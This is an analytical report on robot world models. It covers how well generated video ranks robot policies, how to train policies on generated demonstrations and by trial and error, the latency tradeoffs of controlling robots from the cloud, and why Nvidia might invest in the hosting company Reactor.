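| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO, 8 policies | Yes | Image classifier | Correlation 0.99, absolute error 2.8 points |
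| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin, 4 policies | No | People | Spearman correlation 0.937, absolute error 7.1 points |

Physics simulators are convenient for this research because they record exactly whether the robot completed the task. But agreement with a simulator only shows that the world model imitates that simulator. If LIBERO makes a bowl too slippery, a world model that makes the same mistake is scored as accurate. The first two studies are the most relevant to a company with real robots.

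### Failed grasps that look like successes

Most robot recordings show people successfully completing a task with the robot. They therefore give a world model many examples of a gripper lifting a cup and few of a gripper missing it. When a gripper closes beside the cup and moves up, the model may still show the cup rising with it.

Li and colleagues measured this in RoboTwin. For a baseline world model, the results followed the line

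measured success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

so a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9 percent of the time. A policy that always succeeded would measure about 100 percent. The error therefore flatters weak policies most.

One remedy is to train on failures as well. Zheng and colleagues included about 200 hours of failed attempts in their training data. Without those attempts, the overlap between the robot's outline in generated and real video fell from 0.56 to 0.47 on a familiar dataset. But recording failures takes time on a real robot and risks damaging it.

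Li and colleagues instead created failures by shifting the end point of a recorded movement so that the gripper might miss. The world model then generated several videos of the altered movement. There was no real video to compare these with, but people can still spot errors such as a cup rising when nothing is holding it. The researchers collected human judgements on 44,900 generated videos and trained a second model to detect such errors. They then used its scores to train the world model to generate better videos.

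In a test with 160 altered movements, people found a faulty interaction in 77 videos before this extra training and in 10 after it. GE-Sim 2.0, the best competing model, had nearly as few, with 12. DreamTrue's average absolute error for policies in RoboTwin was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. With ten attempts for each combination of policy, task and difficulty, these errors amount to 17 and 31 attempts out of 240. DreamTrue's total was only one success too high, because most of its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

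Tu and colleagues used a similar method. When they rewarded only physical plausibility, the world model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved or the robot ignored its commands. A still scene could earn the reward because it breaks no laws of physics. They had to reward videos for following the commands as well, and they withheld that reward from videos with serious physical errors, such as objects passing through each other.

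These methods still depend on what the cameras show. Li and colleagues warn that if the gripper hides the point of contact, the scoring model may approve a video that looks right but isn't.

### Strong policies that look weak

World models can also make the opposite mistake. Davies and colleagues compared PrimeSim with a version of the video model Wan 2.2 that had received extra training on LIBERO recordings. The Wan model had a respectable correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO, but it gave these results for the three strongest policies:

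| Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the Wan model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy came last of the three, so a developer who trusted this test would have chosen the wrong one.

A likely reason is that a successful attempt gives the world model more chances to go wrong. The model has to keep the object intact from the robot's first touch until the robot puts it down, and one serious error can turn a success into a failure. If the robot would have failed anyway, the same error may not change the score.

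PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly and was always within 7 points of LIBERO. Its developers had trained it on 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 types of robot. They also made it continue its own generated video through complete tasks, to reduce drift. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these helped, because the Wan model had neither.

### Lenient judges and short lists of policies

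A person or a program has to judge whether each generated attempt succeeded. Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 attempts by hand and found that GPT-4o scored them about one point higher than people did on a five-point scale. It sometimes gave a 4 or a 5 to a video in which the scene had hardly changed.

They tried two remedies, and both helped. They gave the judge detailed rules for partial credit, and told it to use the wrist camera only to detect faults in the video, because that camera's picture breaks down most often. The Spearman correlation was 0.970 with both rules, 0.922 with a simple pass or fail, and 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist camera to decide on success. Replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.989 to 0.944, so the result depends somewhat on the judge, but the correlation remains high without GPT-4o.

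Partial credit also changes what the test measures. Under these rules, a policy gets 3 points if the object falls apart in the video as soon as the robot touches it, and 4 if it does so later in the handling. That is fair, because the policy didn't cause the broken video. But a policy can still earn a good score just by reaching the right object, before the world model has had to predict the difficult part. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the Pearson correlation was 0.901. That figure is more relevant to a customer who wants to know whether a robot will finish the job.

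PrimeSim's judge is a small image classifier that examines each frame separately. It counts an attempt as a success if any frame looks successful, so misclassifying a single frame can make a failed attempt count as a success.

Another weakness is the small number of policies tested. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.94 to 0.998 for a correlation of 0.989 with eight policies. For Tu and colleagues' correlation of 0.983 with six policies, the interval is 0.85 to 0.998. The policies also tend to differ widely in how often they succeed. Davies and colleagues chose versions with success rates from 29 to 85 percent, while a developer often has to choose between two versions only a few percentage points apart.

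Running more attempts makes each policy's score more precise. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the typical random error after 20 attempts is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.11

or 11 points. RoboWorld averaged 523 attempts per policy, which brings this down to about 2 points, and its correlation did rise as the number of attempts grew. But more attempts can't correct a world model that consistently lifts cups the robot has missed.

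### Can a robot learn from generated demonstrations?

Many robot policies learn by imitation. A person operates a robot to perform a task, and the policy learns to choose similar actions when given similar images. With a world model, the person can operate a generated robot instead.

Wang and colleagues built a system in which a user controls a generated robot arm with a keyboard or a simple mechanical device. The resulting demonstrations have the same format as real recordings, so existing policies can train on them without changes.

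To test the quality of this data, they gave each policy exactly 100 demonstrations per task and varied the share that came from the world model. There were five tasks, four with a real robot and one in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. The average scores were:

| Policy | 100 real demonstrations | 100 generated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| ACT | 73.6% | 76.2% |
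| π0.5 | 88.8% | 73.1% |

(For the MuJoCo task, "real" means recorded in MuJoCo.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data are of similar quality. This seems right for the first two policies, whose differences could be due to chance because each policy and mixture had only ten real-robot trials per task. But it overstates the similarity for π0.5, which lost almost 16 points and generally improved as the share of real data increased.

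The experiment shows that generated demonstrations can replace real ones, but not that they save much work. To replace 100 real demonstrations, the researchers first had to collect about 600 real recordings for each task to train the world model. This took one person around six hours.

The 600 recordings were easier to make, since the person could play with the objects without completing the task. The effort could also be worthwhile if a developer wants thousands of demonstrations or plans to use the same world model for testing. But for a single policy that needs 100 demonstrations, recording them on the robot would probably be quicker.

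Of the uses in robotics, this one most needs a fast response, because a person has to steer the generated arm and react to what it does. It suits Reactor's technology better than automatic testing does. But Wang and colleagues' model for the mug task takes up only 176 MB and runs on a consumer graphics card, so a laboratory with a model this small doesn't need a cloud service.

### Can it learn by trial and error?

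A policy can also practise in a generated world without a person. Davies and colleagues did this with a method called GRPO, which compares attempts in groups. The policy makes eight attempts from a given starting situation, and each one scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The method then calculates

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

and makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successes get an advantage of +1.7 and the failures −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

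After 200 training steps inside PrimeSim, without using LIBERO, the policy's success rate in LIBERO had risen from 61.7 to 73.2 percent. This is encouraging, but LIBERO is itself a simulator. In these two training experiments, only Wang and colleagues measured success on a real robot.

False successes are more dangerous here than in testing. Suppose all eight attempts really fail, but in one of them the world model lifts a cup that the gripper missed. The average is then 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the false success gets an advantage of

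(1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33 = +2.6

which is more than each real success got in the earlier example. Training then makes this miss more common. After many rounds, the policy could become very good at producing whatever movement triggers the error, and no better at picking up cups.

This happened in a simpler setting in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program inside a learned imitation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The program learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the imitation more random, which made the trick unreliable.

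A developer can check for this by comparing the success rate in the world model with an outside measurement during training. If the policy is exploiting the model's errors, its success rate in the world model will keep rising while the outside measurement stalls. The success rate in PrimeSim rose 11.8 points, from 60.1 to 71.9 percent, and the rate in LIBERO rose 11.5 points. These results show no sign of exploitation, but Davies and colleagues deliberately kept the training short, and a longer run would give the policy more time to find the model's errors.

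A developer who trains a real robot in a world model still needs measurements from outside the model, and these have to come from real trials. World models can reduce the number of trials needed.

### Is a physics simulator still better?

A physics simulator is usually better for contact between hard objects, because a simulated cup won't dissolve when a gripper touches it. In RoboWorld, the generated scene was typically stable until the robot made contact, when some objects fell apart or changed shape. PrimeSim beat five other world models at predicting how objects respond when a robot pushes, pulls, rotates, shakes or drops them, but it scored only 37.1 in that part of the benchmark. The next best models scored 25.0. PrimeSim did much better at not showing contact that never happened, scoring 85.7.

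Rope, cloth and piles of small pieces are harder to describe with hand-written rules, so world models have more to offer there, as Wang and colleagues' rope and pile tasks suggest. But soft objects are difficult for world models too. When Davies and colleagues tried PrimeSim on unfamiliar clothes-folding scenes, the generated arms followed their commands accurately, while the cloth gradually stopped matching the arms' movements. Another 200 training steps on similar scenes fixed most of this.

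Which method is easier to set up depends on what the developer already has. Wang and colleagues' method replaces building objects by hand with six hours of recording for each task, followed by about 18 hours of training on a high-end chip. A company with a robot but no simulation engineers might prefer it.

Many users can share this work through a larger world model. PrimeSim needed 100 to 200 training steps to follow commands for three types of robot it hadn't trained on, while the video model it was built from couldn't do so after 2,000. This shows that the new robots move correctly in the video, but not yet that PrimeSim can rank policies for them. Davies and colleagues have released the model and its training code, so a customer could adapt it and run it on a platform like Reactor's, if the licence allows.

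Once a scene exists, each run normally costs less in a physics simulator than in a world model, because the simulator doesn't need a large neural network to draw every frame. The world model's advantage is therefore greatest when a developer wants to test in many different scenes and would otherwise have to build each one. For thousands of attempts with the same box on the same table, building the scene once in a simulator is likely to be cheaper.

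Wang and colleagues trained a world model on 10,000 episodes from the simulator MuJoCo, then trained policies on 5 to 100 demonstrations from either MuJoCo or the world model. The two groups of policies performed about equally well and improved at a similar rate as the number of demonstrations grew. This suggests that generated data can be good enough for training, but a developer who already has the simulator gains little from an imitation of it.

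### Combining the two

Developers can combine the two approaches. Several 2026 systems already calculate some things with explicit rules and leave the rest to a neural network.

The robot itself is a good candidate for explicit rules, since its maker knows its exact shape and how its joints move. DreamTrue draws a 3D model of the robot carrying out its commands and uses these pictures to guide the world model, which fills in the objects and their reactions. This requires knowing exactly where the cameras are, but the positions recorded in robot datasets are often slightly wrong. Li and colleagues corrected them by lining up the drawn robot with the real one in existing videos. On one dataset, this cut the average error in the gripper's position from 7.7 pixels to 4.6.

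Another approach is to reconstruct a real scene from camera images and put the result into a simulator that calculates the physics. Wang and colleagues describe a system, PEGASUS, that does this. The reconstruction looks more like the real place than a hand-built scene does, and it keeps track of where things are. However, Jeon and colleagues point out that somebody still needs access to the place and that each scene needs its own reconstruction.

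Simulators can also supply training data for world models. About 16 percent of PrimeSim's data comes from simulation. Simulation could be a cheap way to collect examples of failures in particular, because a simulated robot can drop cups repeatedly without damaging real ones.

### Generating a scene from a description

All the robot tests described so far start from an existing image of a real or simulated scene. Taiuti's claim goes further because it involves generating the environment from a prompt.

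Jeon and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took 175 starting images from RoboArena and used an image-editing model to move the robot into eight new settings, including a spacecraft, an operating room, a mine tunnel and an underwater station. After removing unusable images by hand, they had 746 new starting points without having built any 3D objects. They ran the eight policies from these images, and the scores correlated at 0.970 with the original RoboArena results.

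This shows that generating new test scenes can be quick, and that the ranking of policies barely changes when the surroundings change. But RoboArena's trials didn't take place in mines or underwater stations, and a policy that does best in an ordinary room might not do best there. Somebody would have to test a real robot in one of these places to find out whether the generated tests are accurate there.

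## Can a world model in the cloud control a robot?

A generated world can be paused until the policy has chosen its next action. But a model that helps control a real robot has to respond in time, because objects such as a rolling cup keep moving while the robot waits. A distant data centre can respond quickly enough for some of a robot's decisions, though onboard computers can now make many of the same ones.

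### How soon does a robot need an answer?

Robots usually split control between several programs that run at different speeds:

- Motor control keeps each joint at its target position and corrects for weight and friction. In *Inference*, a guide to running policies on a two-armed robot, the arms update 250 times a second, or every 4 milliseconds.
- Action selection turns camera images into the next movements, which is the policy's job. One of Nvidia's current policies, Cosmos 3 Edge, controls a robot with 15 actions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds.
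- Planning breaks a job such as clearing a table into subtasks, and decides when each one is finished. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, describe a planner that runs about twice a second.

At those rates, an answer from the cloud would arrive this late:

| Delay | Motor control | Action selection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 10 updates | Less than 1 action | Less than 1 update |
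| 100 ms | 25 updates | 1.5 actions | Less than 1 update |
| 1 s | 250 updates | 15 actions | 2 updates |

Motor control therefore has to stay on the robot. Light in an optical fibre travels 800 kilometres in 4 milliseconds, so the chip would have to be within 400 kilometres of the robot even if the computing took no time. A policy that chooses one action at a time could work with a delay of 40 milliseconds but not with 100. A planner could work with either, and might work with a full second if nothing in the scene changes quickly.

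The relevant delay is the time between the camera taking an image and the robot receiving an action based on it. This includes the model's computing time, which is often longer than the trip over the network. MolmoAct 2, a robot policy from the research institute Ai2, takes about 180 milliseconds to produce actions, or 790 if it also reasons about depth, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Its predecessor took 6,700 milliseconds. If Reactor's claimed 40 milliseconds covers only delivery, it would be a small part of the total for a model like MolmoAct 2.

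The harm a delay does also depends on the task. If somebody slides a cup across the table at 10 centimetres a second, the cup moves 4 millimetres in 40 milliseconds, 1 centimetre in 100 milliseconds and 10 centimetres in a second. A robot could still grasp the cup after a 40-millisecond delay, but it would miss after a one-second delay. If the cup is stationary, all three delays are harmless.

### Trying out several futures

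One way to control a robot with a world model is to try out actions in the model first, as in the V-JEPA 2 example earlier. Zheng and colleagues did this with generated video:

1. An ordinary policy suggests up to 32 sequences of actions for the task.
2. The world model generates a video of what each sequence would do.
3. Another AI model watches the videos and scores how well each one completes the task.
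4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

In the simulator RoboTwin, on ten tasks with five scenes each, the method raised the success rate of the policy π0.5 from 58.9 to 78.0 percent with 32 suggestions, and that of a weaker policy, LingBot-VLA, from 41.0 to 62.4 percent. These are large gains for a world model that had never trained on RoboTwin. The predictions don't have to be very accurate, because the robot needs only one good suggestion out of 32.

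There is still a lot of room for improvement. If each of LingBot-VLA's suggestions had an independent 41 percent chance of success, the chance that all 32 would fail is

0.59³² ≈ 0.00000005

so a perfect selection method would almost always succeed. The real result was far lower, which means that suggestions for the same scene tend to fail together, or that the method often picks the wrong one, or both. Training on failed attempts seems to help with picking. Without them, LingBot-VLA's success rate fell by 10.8 points, though π0.5's barely changed.

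The main problem is speed. If each suggestion needed a 129-frame video, which takes even the fast version of the world model 21 seconds, generating 32 of them in turn would take

32 × 21 = 672 seconds

or about 11 minutes. In the cloud, 32 copies of the model could work at once and finish in 21 seconds. This is a good argument for renting chips, since a robot would need them only in short bursts and could never carry that many. But 21 seconds is useless for catching a rolling cup. This kind of planning suits a robot that can afford to stop and think before an important step.

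### Predicting the video and the actions together

A world action model avoids the search. It predicts what the cameras will see next and which actions would bring that about. Zhang and colleagues write the calculation as a product of two probabilities, which in simplified form is

*p*(next images, actions | past) = *p*(next images | past) × *p*(actions | past, next images)

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, guided by a written instruction. If the instruction is to pick up a cup, the model predicts images in which the gripper gets closer to the cup. The second factor is inverse dynamics, which means working out what movement would cause the change between images. Some models, such as DreamZero, generate the images and actions together instead of one after the other.

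Most robot policies of the past few years have been vision-language-action models. According to Nvidia, these start from a model trained on images and text, while a world action model starts from a video or world model. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a model trained to describe a mug doesn't learn what happens to the mug when a gripper closes on it. A world action model has already learned something about this from video, so it should need fewer robot demonstrations.

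Nvidia tested part of this idea by training two policies the same way on the same data. One started from the basic version of its Cosmos 3 world model and had a success rate of 28.1 percent. The other started from a version that had also trained on actions from robots, cars and people, and had a success rate of 36.8 percent. This supports pretraining on actions, but the test didn't compare world action models with the older type, because both policies were world action models.

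A world action model can control a robot without turning its predictions into finished video. LingBot-VA 2.0, the model Zhang and colleagues describe, predicts compressed images, but the robot needs only the actions. A host for such a model may need to stream only short lists of numbers, so fast video delivery, one of Reactor's main selling points, matters less.

### How good are the current models?

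Runway, a company best known for video generators, introduced its world action model Praxis-1 on September 30, 2026. Anyone can now download the model and use it commercially, according to Runway. It takes camera images, the robot's state and a task, and predicts the robot's actions. Customers can train it further for their own robots.

Nvidia ranks policies on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. These are some of the results:

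| Model | Type | Success rate | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | 27.3 billion | About 70 GB |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 36.8% | 16 billion | 40 GB |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 28.0% | 3.3 billion | Over 8 GB |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | World action model | 22.9% | 4 billion | 9.2 GB |

Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 attempts. Its success rate dropped only to 40.0 percent on the hardest tasks, while Cosmos 3 Edge's fell to 11.8 percent. But Praxis-1 failed more than half the time overall, so a factory couldn't rely on it without further training on the factory's tasks.

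Other systems on the list scored higher than Praxis-1. Lakeside reached 51.0 percent with only 5 billion parameters, and AMP1, which Nvidia classes as a language-model agent, reached 86.0 percent. AMP1 also uses depth measurements, which Praxis-1 doesn't, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the gap is so large that developers may decide to use a language model to direct the robot and a world action model, if at all, only for individual movements.

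Nvidia's latest world action model, GR00T 2, can work this way, among others. AI agents can call on it to perform skills in sequence and to recover from errors. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that it succeeded in an average of 71 percent of attempts across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task, and 95 percent after five. With no demonstrations of these tasks, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. The results can't be compared with those from RoboLab because the tasks are different, but five demonstrations per task is very few for a 95 percent success rate.

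Odyssey-3, from the Californian company Odyssey, is an interactive world model that needs a separate controller to turn its predictions into robot commands. Inc. Russia reports that the two together have operated several robot arms after training on a few dozen hours of demonstrations. The arms retried failed grasps on their own, although the training data contained no retries. These results are promising but hard to compare with Praxis-1's, because Inc. Russia gives no success rate. The public preview of Odyssey-3 offers only generated environments, so outside developers can't yet use it to control a robot.

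### Moving while the model computes

Cosmos 3 Edge runs on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's most powerful family of computers for robots. Each run of the model produces 32 actions, and the robot carries out 15 a second, so one batch covers

32 ÷ 15 = 2.13 seconds

of movement. Robotics researchers call such a batch an action chunk. It lets a fairly slow model control a robot smoothly.

Suppose a similar model runs in the cloud, and 400 milliseconds pass between the camera taking an image and the new batch reaching the robot. If the robot finishes each batch before requesting another, it would move for 2.13 seconds and then stand still for 0.4 seconds, spending 16 percent of its time waiting.

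The solution is to ask early. In 400 milliseconds the robot carries out

0.4 × 15 = 6 actions

so it can send a new image when it has six actions left, and the next batch arrives just as it finishes them. By then, the first six actions in the new batch are out of date. The robot skips them and uses the other 26.

The robot now moves without stopping, but it may react slowly. If somebody knocks over the cup just after the robot has sent an image, the robot won't send another for

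26 ÷ 15 = 1.73 seconds

and will need another 0.4 seconds to receive new actions. It can react sooner by sending a new image as soon as each batch arrives, at the cost of running the model more often:

| When the robot sends an image | Actions used from each batch | Longest reaction time | Model runs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| With six actions left | 26 | 2.13 s | 35 |
| As soon as the last batch arrives | 6 | 0.8 s | 150 |

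Frequent requests therefore cut the reaction time by more than half but use over four times as much computing. With a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 400, the longest reaction time could be about 0.2 seconds. With a delay of one second, it would be at least 2 seconds.

Overlapping the work means the model must choose the robot's next actions while the robot is still carrying out earlier ones. If the model simply continues from its own predicted images, its predictions can drift away from reality. LingBot-VA 2.0 instead starts from the latest real image each time and predicts how the scene will change while the robot finishes its current actions.

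Zhang and colleagues report a peak rate of 225 actions a second with this method, but that doesn't mean the robot reacts to 225 new images a second. As with frame rate in generated video, a system can produce many actions a second and still respond slowly.

### More computing power without a bigger robot

Taiuti gave Shao two arguments for running models in the cloud. The first is that developers get more computing power without adding hardware to each robot. *Remote inference*, a guide from LiveKit, which sells real-time video connections, makes a similar argument and adds that a fleet of robots can share the cloud computers.

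Nvidia's models support the first argument. The two Cosmos 3 policies in the table had the same kind of training, and the larger one had a success rate 14 points higher. Nvidia runs the smaller one on the robot and the larger one on a workstation. However, Lakeside beat both with almost as few parameters as the smaller one, so better training can make up for a smaller size.

Even Praxis-1 might be able to run on a robot. Its 70 GB would fit into the largest Thor computer, which has up to 128 GB of memory. The difficulty is reading all the parameters from memory quickly enough. At two bytes each, they take up 54.6 GB. Nvidia gives a memory speed of 273 GB a second for the T3000, a smaller Thor computer with similar performance. One pass through the network at that speed would take at least

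54.6 ÷ 273 = 0.2 seconds

and four denoising steps would take 0.8. In that time a robot at 15 actions a second would carry out 12 actions, which a batch of 32 could cover. Storing the parameters with a quarter as many digits could cut the time to 0.2 seconds, if the actions remained good enough. This is a rough lower limit, and it assumes that every pass uses all the parameters. A B200 in a data centre reads its memory about 30 times as fast, so the cloud has a clear advantage for a model this large.

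Sharing chips may be the stronger part of the argument for the cloud. If the model needs 0.2 seconds of a chip's time per batch and each robot requests a batch every 1.73 seconds, one chip could serve up to eight robots. A shared chip can also serve other robots while one is switched off or charging, when an onboard computer would sit idle.

The robot would also use less power. According to Nvidia, Jetson Thor works within 130 watts, and at that rate an eight-hour shift uses

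130 W × 8 h = 1.04 kWh

which is a heavy load for a robot that runs on a battery. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the robot still needs a computer for motor control and has to compress and send its camera images. The chip in the data centre also uses electricity, so the cloud moves much of the power use elsewhere. For an arm that is bolted to a factory floor and plugged into the wall, this hardly matters.

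### New computers without new robots

Taiuti also argues that a company can upgrade the computers running its models without replacing hardware across its fleet of robots. This is an advantage because a robot can stay in service for years, while AI models outgrow their chips much sooner.

But models can also be made to run faster on existing hardware. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* describes how engineers sped up an earlier Nvidia policy with 3 billion parameters. On the same onboard computer, they cut the time for each batch of actions from about 126 milliseconds to 40. They stored most of the model's numbers with fewer digits and calculated some values once instead of at every denoising step. The robot's success rate in simulated tasks stayed about the same.

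Jetson AI Lab's measurement is a useful comparison for Reactor's 40 milliseconds because the lab specifies what it measured, which is the median time for the whole model to run with one camera and four denoising steps. The model needs no network connection. However, it is a vision-language-action model, which requires less computation than a large world action model.

A company can also update the software on onboard computers over the internet, so the cloud's advantage is only in the hardware. A computer near the robots can provide many of the same benefits. Nvidia runs its larger Cosmos 3 policy on a workstation with a single graphics card, and the robot sends it images over a network and receives batches of actions in return. A factory could upgrade that workstation without touching its robots, and avoid the delay of communicating with a distant data centre. Cloud control makes more sense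 for a company with a few robots in each of many places, such as shops or private homes.

### Lost connections and late answers

A robot needs a safe response when the network fails. In the earlier example, it has at most 2.13 seconds of actions in reserve. The sample code in an older Reactor guide waits three seconds before reconnecting after an error, unless the service suggests a different delay. With that default, the robot would run out of actions before it tried to reconnect. A robot arm above a table can usually just stop, but a walking robot could fall over, and a robot carrying a pot of boiling water has to put it down before stopping.

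Occasional late answers can be a problem even if the connection never fails. Suppose that one request in a thousand takes a second instead of 400 milliseconds. At 150 requests a minute, this happens

150 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 9 times an hour

A robot that sends an image after every batch can keep using its older actions while it waits for a response, because each batch contains far more actions than it normally uses. But if the robot waits until it has only six actions left, it will pause every time. A host that sells robot control should therefore publish its slowest response times as well as its typical one.

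Reactor's software updates its network statistics only every two seconds, which is fine for finding out why a robot paused but much too slow for triggering an emergency stop. In two seconds, the arms in the earlier example would make 500 motor updates.

The robot also needs to check the actions it receives, because a model can output a dangerous movement even when the connection is good. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, a guide to robot software, describes a program that joins the batches of actions into a continuous motion, then checks every point against the limits of the joints and a model of the surroundings before passing the motion to the motors. Nvidia sells a version of the T3000, the IGX T3000, with built-in safety functions for robots that work near people.

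Robots therefore need onboard computers even with the best cloud service, and developers only have to decide how powerful those computers should be. Nvidia advises robotics startups to run their models locally, citing the cloud's recurring cost, delays and dependence on a network. Nvidia has an interest in giving this advice because it sells onboard computers, but its objections about delays and network dependence are sound.

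It makes sense for most robots to keep motor control, safety checks and a small policy onboard, and to use the cloud for planning and for difficult decisions that can wait. If the connection fails, the small policy can finish the movement or stop the robot safely.

### Has anyone controlled a real robot through Reactor?

As of early December 2026, no Reactor customer is publicly known to control a real robot through its service. The closest public example is Praxis-1, a model that can control robots. Runway's product page lists "hosted inference on Reactor" as one way to run it, so Reactor does host the model, although none of the public model lists described earlier includes it. The page doesn't name anyone who uses Praxis-1 this way. Developers can also run it on their own hardware, and may prefer to.

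Reactor's connection seems suitable in principle. A program can send live camera video to a model, and the model can return structured messages as well as video, so it could send the robot's actions as messages. Runway's *Policy Model* already offers an earlier model, GWM-1, through a cloud service that takes in camera images and the robot's state and returns a batch of actions. Runway adapts that model to each customer's robot, whereas Reactor mainly supplies the computing.

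Hosting a world action model may also be easier than hosting a live video session. If the model needs only the latest images, any free machine can answer the next request, as with a chatbot. Models such as LingBot-VA 2.0 use a history of earlier images and actions, so a host still has to store that history or send it again. But moving a session to another chip would interrupt a game that needs a new frame every 50 milliseconds, while a robot with two seconds of actions in reserve can wait. Reactor's skill at running live sessions may therefore be less of an advantage over ordinary AI hosts in robot control than in games.

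Reactor could test this with the robots it plans to buy, by running the same policy on the same arm, first from a nearby computer and then from its cloud. Success rates alone might hide the difference, because a robot that pauses after every batch can still pick up every object. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) proposes measuring how long each success takes on real robots, instead of only counting successes within a time limit. The PhAIL benchmark also reports how many items a robot moves in an hour and how long it works between failures (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). A warehouse owner would learn more from those two numbers, measured with and without the cloud, than from any latency figure Reactor has published.

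## Why would Nvidia invest in Reactor?

Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained publicly why it invested in Reactor. Shao quotes nobody from Nvidia and says only that the deal gives it a stake in the infrastructure for running interactive models. Any account of Nvidia's motives is therefore inferred from what it sells and how it and its rivals have treated similar startups.

Nvidia's most likely motive is to keep world models running on its chips. Amazon and AMD also want world models to run on their chips, and Reactor reportedly uses Amazon's as well as Nvidia's. The financial return is probably secondary, since even a very successful investment of a few million dollars would not noticeably change Nvidia's profits.

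### What Nvidia sells to robot makers

Nvidia has three main product lines for robotics:

- Cosmos is a family of world models, which Nvidia gives away. The latest generation, Cosmos 3, came out in June under an open licence, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. The largest version, Super, is for the most accurate video, Nano is for faster work, and Edge runs on the robot.
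- Isaac is software for simulating and training robots. Isaac Sim calculates the physics, and Isaac Lab trains policies in simulation. In October, Nvidia added a library of more than 2,000 ready-made objects for simulated factories and robots.
- Jetson is a line of computers that go inside robots. Agile Robots, for example, plans to sell a 1.4-metre humanoid from early 2027 with a Jetson Thor inside, and each one it builds will need another Thor.

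Nvidia makes its money on the hardware. The software is there to make people need more of it, as a project that Sereact (2026), a German maker of warehouse robots, announced with Nvidia in October shows. Its robots sort clothes that customers have sent back to the retailer Zalando, and the policy improves as follows:

1. The robots record their attempts to pick up and sort the clothes.
2. Isaac Lab turns the recordings into thousands of simulated variations.
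3. Cosmos redraws these with other fabrics, packaging and lighting.
4. Sereact trains the policy on the results, using Nvidia's data-centre chips.
5. The new policy attempts variations it hasn't seen. If it passes, it goes to the real robots. If it fails, the system generates more examples of the cases it got wrong and trains it again.

Nebius runs all this, and customers pay only for computing and storage, not for Cosmos itself. Each failed test therefore leads to more paid chip time, which benefits Nvidia.

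Reactor's plans for robotics overlap with two of the three product lines. Generated scenes could replace some of the scenes that developers build for Isaac Sim, and robots that rely on the cloud could use cheaper Jetsons. Nvidia can accept both as long as the cloud runs on its chips. If a robot maker buys a cheaper Jetson and rents time on an Nvidia data-centre chip, Nvidia earns less from the Jetson but more from data-centre chips.

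### How could a hosting platform sell more chips?

Live video needs an unusual number of chips per user. Krea's 14-billion-parameter model, described earlier, was so demanding that one B200 could serve only one person. Suppose a game built on a model like this has 10,000 people playing at once, and the host keeps a fifth of its chips free for new arrivals. It needs

10,000 ÷ 0.8 = 12,500 chips

A single moderately popular game would need 2,500 chips even if five players could share each one. Reactor has reserved hundreds, so one such game could need several times its present capacity.

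Developers can't release such a game unless they can run the model, and most small studios can't hire engineers who know how to keep thousands of live sessions going. If Reactor makes this easy, developers will build some applications that they otherwise wouldn't, all of which will need chips.

However, Reactor also tries to reduce the number of chips each session needs. TurboServe, the scheduler from Shengshu, cut chip costs by 37.2 percent at the same speed. If Reactor achieved a similar saving in chips, the number of sessions would have to grow by a factor of

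1 ÷ (1 − 0.372) = 1.59

or 59 percent, just to bring the demand for chips back to where it started. This seems achievable in a market that is still tiny, where many uses are too expensive to try. Nvidia evidently expects cheaper sessions to bring more use, since it gives away FlashDreams, which makes world models faster on its own chips.

Reactor rents its Nvidia chips from AWS and Nebius, though, which have already paid for them, so Nvidia gains only when these companies order more. AWS could instead meet the demand with a chip of its own.

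### Does Reactor run on Amazon's chips?

Amazon's Trainium chip can run models as well as train them, despite its name. The best evidence that Reactor uses it is a remark that Schmidtchen, Reactor's chief technology officer, made to Amazon's science blog in late September. Nexithon Technologies quotes Schmidtchen as saying that efficiency depends on "how you schedule the inference on the given chip, in our case Trainium".

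The remark is about scheduling and doesn't compare Trainium with Nvidia's chips, so Nexithon Technologies goes too far when it says the remark names Trainium as "the deciding chip". If the quotation is accurate, it shows that Reactor runs something on Trainium.

Reactor probably uses Amazon's Trainium chips, but there is no public figure for how much of its work runs on them. Amazon's article on world-model companies that use Trainium discusses Odyssey and Decart, but not Reactor. When Reactor launched in May with AWS as its preferred cloud provider, an AWS executive praised "purpose-built chips" in Reactor's press release without naming any.

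Even a small amount of work moving to another company's chips would matter to Nvidia. A program that runs fast on one company's chip usually needs a lot of rewriting to run fast on another's, which is one of the main reasons customers stay with Nvidia. Reactor employs specialists in this rewriting. Once a model runs fast on both companies' chips, Reactor can send each session to whichever is cheaper, and its customers might never notice. If many model developers relied on Reactor, Nvidia could lose a lot of work because of one small company's decisions.

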